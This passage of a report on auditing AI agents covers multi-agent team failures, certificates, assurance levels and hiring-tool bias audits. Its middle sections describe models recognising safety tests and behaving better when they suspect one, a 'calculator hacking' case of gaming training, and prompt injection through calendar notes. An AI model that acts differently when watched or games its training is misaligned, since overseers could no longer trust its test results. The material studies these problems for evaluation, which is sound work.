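| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

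In a fourth set of scenarios, groups arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the user's agent nearly always passed the request on, and in at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order or made the booking had been sent it. But that agent had the message in its context when it did so in only 47% to 67% of cases.

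Part of the single agent's advantage is that it has all the information in one place. In the clinic scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did 36 points worse as a team than as a single agent when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but only 4 points worse when each patient gave all the facts in one call. Opus 5 teams, however, did better in the clinic when their agents could not message each other, with 81% success against 70%, although the agents could still read shared patient notes.

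Better instructions and software closed many of the gaps. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents better instructions, including not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. In the meal and trip scenarios, they reran failed cases. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 46% of the reruns with nothing changed, and in 73% when the software blocked an agent from checking out while it had unread messages.

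### What an audit of one agent shows

An audit of a single agent shows what a model does when it has the whole task, all the information and nobody else to leave a problem to. This is useful to know about each member of a team, but it does not establish how the team will behave, which Reynolds would call a failure of composition. The factors that made the biggest difference in these experiments, such as a safety lead or a block on unread messages, are part of the team's design, which an auditor of one agent never sees.

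An audit of agents could therefore include the team among its validity conditions: how many agents there are, what each does, which has authority over the final result, and whether they share resources with other people's agents. A deployer controls most of this and could test the assembled team before using it. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times, because the same team can do well in one run and badly in the next.

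An AI agent in use may interact with other people's agents, which its deployer doesn't control. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents each choose one of two roads. They then added one sentence warning that others might follow the same travel tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction without all getting stuck on one road. An auditor who tested one agent would see only a reasonable response to a warning. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations of agents, but an auditor can only guess which agents a product will interact with next year.

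### How often models recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that the model behaved naturally during testing. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to do this, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These results show how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

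Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and how often that reasoning mentions a test depends heavily on the test. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the firm Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models respond to cues about preferences, found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of runs under every condition.

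Figures for a single model can vary just as widely. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives a rate of 10% to 15% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, for a rise from 20% to 80% during the same model's training. A percentage therefore means little unless the test is named.

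A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of recognition in the internal activity of all six open models it examined. In the Olmo family, whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training, the signal was present before any fine-tuning, grew stronger during the first stage of fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that written mentions of the test in the same family became much more common only in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An auditor who counted only written mentions might think that the earlier copies had not noticed the test.

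### How much recognition distorts results

The strongest evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test comes from experiments that suppress this suspicion inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic's researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which is consistent with it having behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

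Feng and colleagues show why such a result is hard to interpret. They found 5,000 neurons linked to mentions of a test in the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. Suppressing these neurons nearly eliminated the mentions and also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test, and losing the written mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half arose because the same neurons also promote refusal directly, so suppressing them would weaken refusals whether or not the model suspected a test. The model recognizing a test without mentioning it could explain some of the rest. Experiments that suppress recognition may therefore exaggerate its effect on safety.

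A model can still behave differently in tests after its detectable mentions of being tested are suppressed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two coding models to use a certain style of annotation more often in tests than in real work, then suppressed every detectable mention of a test. The difference remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other. Because they had trained the difference into the models, the result doesn't show that such differences are common.

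Other results suggest that the distortion is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The main result of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* hardly changed when every run that mentioned a test was removed.

A model can also be less safe under test than in use, so an auditor can't assume that the difference always goes the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests in a test if there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it took a prompt to be a test of its ability rather than its safety.

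The evidence seems to justify more doubt about some tests than others. Recognising a test is a serious problem in staged scenarios meant to reveal whether a model would deceive people, because a model that could do so would have a reason to behave well when tested. It matters less for questions such as whether a model transcribes a medication name correctly. Apollo Research (2026), a firm that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with the problem, and that they may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without it. Apollo has an interest in getting that access, but Montoya's result supports the argument, since an outsider who reads only a model's text could miss the difference. Auditors could at least report, alongside each score, how often the model recognised the test.

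### Forecasts checked against real use

Test results can predict behaviour in use quite well if the tests resemble that use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took random samples of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. They had a newer model write the next reply, and another model counted the replies that contained misbehaviour. After OpenAI released the newer model, they counted misbehaviour in its real conversations in the same way. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

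Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, accurate enough to distinguish rare problems from common ones but not to promise a customer a particular rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual safety test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. For those, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. The models also seemed to suspect a test about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real ones.

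For GPT-5.4, the method worked only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

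Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment did not match the live one closely enough, for example in how tools responded. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, differences between the test and live environments may therefore cause larger forecast errors than changes in what users ask.

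That may not be true of a hospital or a bank, whose users can change much more abruptly than ChatGPT's. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, coding agents and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so their figures are weak evidence about those uses. Forecasts based on public collections of conversations were weaker but still informative, and outside auditors could make them without OpenAI's private data.

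Before switching to a new version, a deployer that keeps records of its conversations could replay last month's through it and compare the replies, much as a hospital runs a sepsis model silently before acting on its alerts. This would test the new version on the deployer's own users, with its own instructions, but it would cover only the next reply in each conversation. For an agent that edits records or sends orders, the deployer would also have to build a convincing imitation of the systems the agent acts on.

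## What does a certificate allow a buyer to conclude?

Few buyers can build such an imitation, so many ask the provider for a certificate instead. A company that sells AI agents may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, but only AIUC-1 involves testing the agent.

### What each certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier reads documents, interviews staff and checks whether the organisation follows its own procedures, such as those for assessing the risks of a new product. The certifier doesn't have to test any model. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. A company that replaces the model in its product keeps the certificate as long as it followed its procedures,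 but the certifier can withdraw the certificate if the company stops following them.

SOC 2 is strictly a report, though buyers often treat it as a certificate. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) explains that licensed independent accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. For example, they might check whether a company cuts off employees' access to customer data on the day they leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a past period, usually three to twelve months. If that period ended in December, a buyer who reads the report in October has no evidence from it about the nine months since. The criteria may also change soon. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes them, is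 taking comments on a new draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls, some of them against risks that a SOC 2 report leaves out, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work on AIUC-1, reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, between annual audits. If a provider swaps the agent's model the day after a test, customers could use the new model for about three months before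 the next test. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, another audit firm, so certificates issued a year apart may rest on different requirements.

Common Criteria, an older scheme for the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards, is much stricter about versions. The maker lists the security functions it wants evaluated, the threats they should resist and the assumptions about where people will use the product. A licensed laboratory then evaluates one named version in one configuration, and a national body issues the certificate. Since 2019, certificates that other countries recognise have lasted five years. If the maker changes the product, the certificate covers only the old version. The national body can extend it to the new version after reviewing a description of a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

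| Certificate | What it covers | Evidence | Period | If the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Documents, interviews and records | Three years, with yearly checks | Stays in force if the company followed its procedures |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Controls over information systems | Accountants' tests of the controls | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Remains evidence about the past period only |
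| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Adversarial tests and an audit of controls | Annual audit, with quarterly retests | The new version may run for about three months before a retest |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in one configuration | Laboratory evaluation against stated threats | Five years | Covers only the old version until the certifier accepts the new one |

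Common Criteria comes closest to the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues want, but it also shows their drawback. Software makers frequently publish security patches, and a buyer who installs one is no longer using the certified version. Staying on that version means using a product with known security holes.

A precise scope helps only the buyers who read it. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. A company that connected its computers to the internet was outside those assumptions. The certificate was accurate and the assumptions were public, but buyers who took the certificate as evidence of protection against determined hackers were mistaken.

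### Three certificates and an untested task

Suppose a hospital buys an agent from a provider that holds all three AI certificates. The provider built the agent to answer patients' billing questions, and AIUC tested it in that role. The hospital then connects it to the clinic calendar and lets it reschedule appointments. A patient on blood thinners asks to move a routine blood test, and the agent offers the first free slot, three weeks later. The patient accepts, and nobody notices that three weeks is too long to wait.

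The agent leaked no data, nobody attacked it, and it did what the patient asked. Every auditor's finding is still true. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that the provider has a procedure for assessing the risks of its own products, but the hospital chose this use and may never have told the provider. The SOC 2 report is evidence that the provider protected its systems during the period examined. The AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that the billing agent resisted the attacks in the test. None of the three gives the hospital reason to think the agent can tell an urgent appointment from a routine one.

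The earlier results on prompt injection may also not hold for the hospital's new configuration. Calendar entries contain notes typed by patients and staff, so hidden instructions have a new way to reach the agent, which can now change records as well as read them.

A buyer may be unable to tell whether a certificate covers the system it uses, because the provider may have defined the scope too loosely. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the provider decides which agent to certify and with which tools, data flows and deployment context. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which of these, and which model versions, the audit covered, and warns that a vague scope usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. Zeltser also suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest and reading how the auditor tested the controls on safety and society, because a provider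 can satisfy some of those controls with documents alone.

If the hospital had had a list of the tested tools, it would quickly have seen that the calendar was not on it. It could then have replayed 200 past rescheduling requests on a copy of the calendar and asked a nurse to review the results. The certificates would still have spared it from examining the provider's password rules and backups.

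### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

A certificate is evidence of quality only if good products hold it more often than bad ones. Suppose 70% of the agents on the market resist prompt injection well, and 90% of these hold a certificate, compared with 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 agents, 630 good ones and 90 bad ones are certified, so a buyer who picks a certified agent has an 87.5% chance of getting a good one.

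Suppose 70% of agents can reschedule appointments safely, and 60% of those safe agents hold a certificate, as do 60% of the others. The chance that a certified agent can reschedule safely is still 70%, and two more certificates that were equally common in both groups would not change it.

That may be slightly too pessimistic, because a careful company is probably more likely both to get certified and to build an agent that copes with unfamiliar tasks. If 60% of safe agents and 50% of unsafe ones held each certificate, and the certificates were independent, holding all three would raise the chance that an agent is safe from 70% to about 80%. But they are not independent, because one compliance team may prepare for all three, and one firm can work on all three, as Schellman does. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint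 offering in October 2026 that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. The second and third certificates therefore probably add much less than the first.

A certificate can be a bad sign. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without privacy seals, using data on which sites were unsafe for visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did little checking, so bad sites could easily get a seal, and they had the most to gain from looking respectable. Seals from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were a mildly good sign.

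TRUSTe also promised to recheck the holders of its seals every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped this recheck in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

An AIUC-1 certificate takes far more work to get than a website seal did, so Edelman's result may not apply to AI agents. But auditors face the same pressure to be lenient, because providers choose them and they compete for repeat business. Zeltser reports that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. If weak providers can find an undemanding auditor, buyers will no longer be able to use the certificate to tell them from strong ones.

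Members of the public seem to respond to labels even though they can't judge the checks behind them. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. Labels increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels can ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well a model performs, which is the hospital's problem. The survey doesn't show whether the added trust is deserved. By Jacovi and Miller's test, that trust is warranted only if a worse system would have been denied the label.

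### What certificates do well

The best argument for certificates is that they spare buyers from repeating the same inspection. Suppose 200 hospitals are considering the same agent, and each would need 40 hours to examine the provider's security, for a total of 8,000 hours. If one auditor instead spends 600 hours and each hospital spends four hours reading the report, the total is 1,400. Schellman, which profits from such audits, lists slow, bespoke risk assessments among the problems that AIUC-1 addresses, and this calculation supports its claim. The saving is largest for questions with the same answer for every customer, such as whether the provider encrypts its backups. How well an agent reschedules appointments depends on each hospital's calendar and patients, so hospitals can share much less of the testing.

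An auditor may also see evidence that no provider would show to 200 customers. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A small hospital, for example, could do little with a log of attempted break-ins even if the provider shared it.

Certificates can also deter false claims, because a company seeking one has to say which controls it runs, and an outsider then looks for them. A salesperson can call an agent "secure" without meaning anything definite. Public registers make certificates harder to fake. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced that companies in its public register of cloud and AI providers could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. Some companies presumably also fix faults before the auditor arrives, which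 benefits customers who never read the report.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same scope can differ greatly in thoroughness. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit of a frontier AI company.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company.

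Suppose a company tells an auditor that its monitoring software blocks nearly all attempts to use its model for cyberattacks. An AAL-1 auditor might try some attacks and read the company's own test results. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the engineers and check internal records for attacks that got through. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not switched on stricter monitoring just for the audit.

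A higher assurance level makes a finding more certain but not broader. If an auditor reached AAL-4 on how the hospital's agent answers billing questions, the hospital would still know nothing about how the agent reschedules appointments. Common Criteria has a comparable scale of seven levels, and Windows 2000 was certified at level four, but its evaluators assumed that users would be friendly. A buyer who compares audits by level alone could easily prefer a thorough audit that doesn't cover the buyer's task to a less thorough one that does.

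### Who accredits the auditors

In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. According to Sensiba, it granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, so no certifier has held one from ANAB for much more than two years. US states license the accountants who perform SOC 2 audits, and other accountants review their firms' work. National bodies license the laboratories that perform Common Criteria evaluations.

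AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The auditors collect evidence and write reports. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents, which gives it a reason to be strict. That reason is strongest for failures that lead to insurance claims, but a patient who waits too long for a blood test may never make a claim.

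Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI companies, and a non-profit to oversee those auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor.

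The paper's many authors include two people from AIUC, one of them a co-founder, and one from UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Such firms stand to gain if audits become normal. But self-interest does not easily explain the paper's proposal to give an independent accreditor authority over agent audits, because the accreditor would take over a power that AIUC now holds.

### An accord without qualified auditors

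Who may audit became a more urgent question on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

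*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a specialist team for six months and give it access to unreleased models, another could pay for a two-week documentation review by a firm that helped design its controls, and both could say they had kept the commitment. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can also define the scope of their own oversight.

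On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

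Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Reports should also state their scope and limits, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which, as the article discloses, sells the kind of service the article discusses. The article also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, which could bring Schellman work. Other firms have a stake too. The accounting firm EY, for example, sells audits and risk advice, and it published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, a guide for company boards by Smith, Link and colleagues (2026). The UK government valued Britain's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024.

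Some of these proposals deserve more suspicion than others, though a commercial interest does not make them wrong. Disclosing conflicts of interest would put some burden on established firms and help buyers, whoever did the audit. Requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it, possibly over small research groups that know more about testing models. Desai does accept that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring skills the other may lack, and warns against making assessments too expensive for small developers.

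Congress could settle the matter by law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification. The accord states that its measures might eventually become law, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. In the meantime, the companies could do much of this themselves by publishing each auditor's name, qualifications, financial ties, scope and assurance level.

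Even then, the hospital would learn only a little about its agent. The accord is about whether developers can control the risks from their frontier models, including the risks that a model will help with a chemical attack or break into other systems. A sound audit of those controls would be a good reason to worry less about the model underneath the agent, but the hospital would still need its nurse to check the 200 rescheduled appointments.

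## When does the law let an institution rely on an audit of other conditions?

A New York City rule sets out when an employer, such as a hospital, may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants when it uses a hiring tool. The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent rule, but it divides the work of checking a system between provider and deployer according to the purpose for which the provider sells it. Medicines regulators have relied on one another's reviews for decades, as have aircraft regulators, and their experience shows what careful reliance involves.

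### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets employers use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees being considered for promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

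The city's rules narrow the law to cases where the employer relies only on a tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A hospital that gave AI Interviewer's score and the candidate's CV equal weight would need no audit. The rules also exclude the output of software that merely transcribes an interview. AI Interviewer can still fall under the law because it scores candidates, but the law does not require a separate audit of its transcription, where a strong accent is most likely to cause errors.

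Eightfold calculated its impact ratios from scoring rates, but for a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor uses selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

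Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores candidates for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law requires no specific action after such a result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer that published the 0.33 and kept using the tool would have complied with the law.

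### Whose data the auditor may use

The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* normally require an audit to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. An employer may rely on an audit built on other employers' records only if it gave the auditor its own records as well or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead.

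Suppose a hospital adopts a tool in January, a month after an auditor tested it on applicants to banks and shops. Because the hospital has never used the tool, it may rely on that audit until December, when the audit will be a year old. For the next audit, it must either commission its own or pool its 11 months of records with those of other institutions. If it has too few records, it may also use test data. After three years, it will probably have enough records that the law no longer allows test data, but it may still use pooled records.

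Tightening the requirements as an employer builds up a record is sensible, since a new user has no results to examine. But the rules set no minimum for the share of the pool that must come from an employer's own records, and they don't require the auditor to report each employer's results separately. The employers in a pool also don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An audit could therefore combine a hospital's records on nurses with other employers' records on warehouse staff and bank managers, without showing the hospital's results separately.

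The figures below are a hypothetical example. The hospital's Asian applicants are mostly nurses who trained in the Philippines, and the tool mishears many of them. At the other employers, the tool treats both groups alike.

| Employer | White applicants selected | Asian applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All the others | 2,300 of 4,600 (50%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) | 1.00 |
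| Pooled audit | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 920 of 2,000 (46%) | 0.92 |

The hospital can lawfully post the last row on its website. The hospital's own ratio of 0.60 is far below the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact, but applicants would not learn this from the summary. Even if the tool had rejected all 400 of the hospital's Asian applicants, the pooled ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

Pooling can also make fair employers look unfair. Suppose one employer selects 60% of its applicants, whatever their race, and another selects 20%. If the first has 900 white and 100 Asian applicants and the second has 100 white and 900 Asian applicants, the pooled selection rates are 56% for white applicants and 24% for Asian applicants, a ratio of 0.43.

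Pooling also makes scoring rates less informative, because they are measured against the median of the whole pool. If 98% of the hospital's white applicants and 90% of its Asian applicants score above that median, the hospital's ratio is 0.92, even if its own pass mark is much higher and excludes most of the Asian applicants.

There is a good argument for pooling, though, because many employers have few applicants in some groups, and a pool gives them a steadier figure. In the city's "culture fit" example, only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median. If two more had done so, their ratio would have risen from 0.33 to 0.56. The obvious compromise is to publish both the pooled row and the employer's own, with the number of applicants in each. This would cost very little, since the auditor already has the employer's records.

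Test data can be even further from the tool's real use. The city's only requirement for such data is that the summary describe where they came from. The city forbids auditors from using software to infer real applicants' race, but it allows synthetic interviews like Eightfold's, which probably reveal less about how the tool treats real people.

### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear what data they used. One audit based on test data used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores give no information about the tool, and they tend to make any tool look fair because they do not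 depend on race or sex.

Readers of the reports based on historical data often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The pooling rule can allow this. But employers often set different pass marks for the same tool, so employers that report identical figures can treat applicants quite differently.

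The yearly deadline does not guarantee recent evidence either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Since the reports didn't include version numbers, outsiders couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from a new version of the tool or from different applicants. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job.

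The law still made unfavourable results public, since 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance. An audit can compare 14 combinations of sex and race, some with very few people, so a fair tool will often produce one low ratio. But 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data in an audit belonged to a single group, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

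Most employers published nothing. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool carries enough weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one.

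Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) The city's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which may explain much of the difference. Nobody has established that any of the 17 was a violation, and the department declined to investigate them fully.

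The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was poorly placed to detect any because it relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The 32 companies also came from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, so they could not have included a company that used a tool and published nothing. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to assume that limited enforcement means low risk, since violations often come to light only through structured reviews.

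The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It would not research why so few people complain, or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Enforcement may be getting stricter anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

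Perfect enforcement would catch missing audits, auditors who aren't independent, and summaries that don't explain scores produced by a random number generator, but not the hospital in the table, because it followed the rules.

### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, and certain safety components of products that other EU laws regulate, such as lifts.

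Much depends on a system's intended purpose. *Article 26*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of part of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions for use, the sales materials and the technical documentation. The instructions for use are the information a provider gives deployers about the intended purpose and proper use. Including sales materials makes it harder for a provider to make broad claims in a brochure and withdraw them in the manual. If an advertisement claims that an interview tool works with every accent, a deployer could argue that accented speech is part of the intended purpose.

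In many cases, no outsider checks whether a high-risk AI system is fit for its purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including hiring tools, assess their own products without a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has designated for such work). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. The main exception in Annex III is biometrics, where a provider that has not fully applied the official standards needs a notified body. Products such as lifts follow the procedures in their own laws, some of which require an outside assessment.

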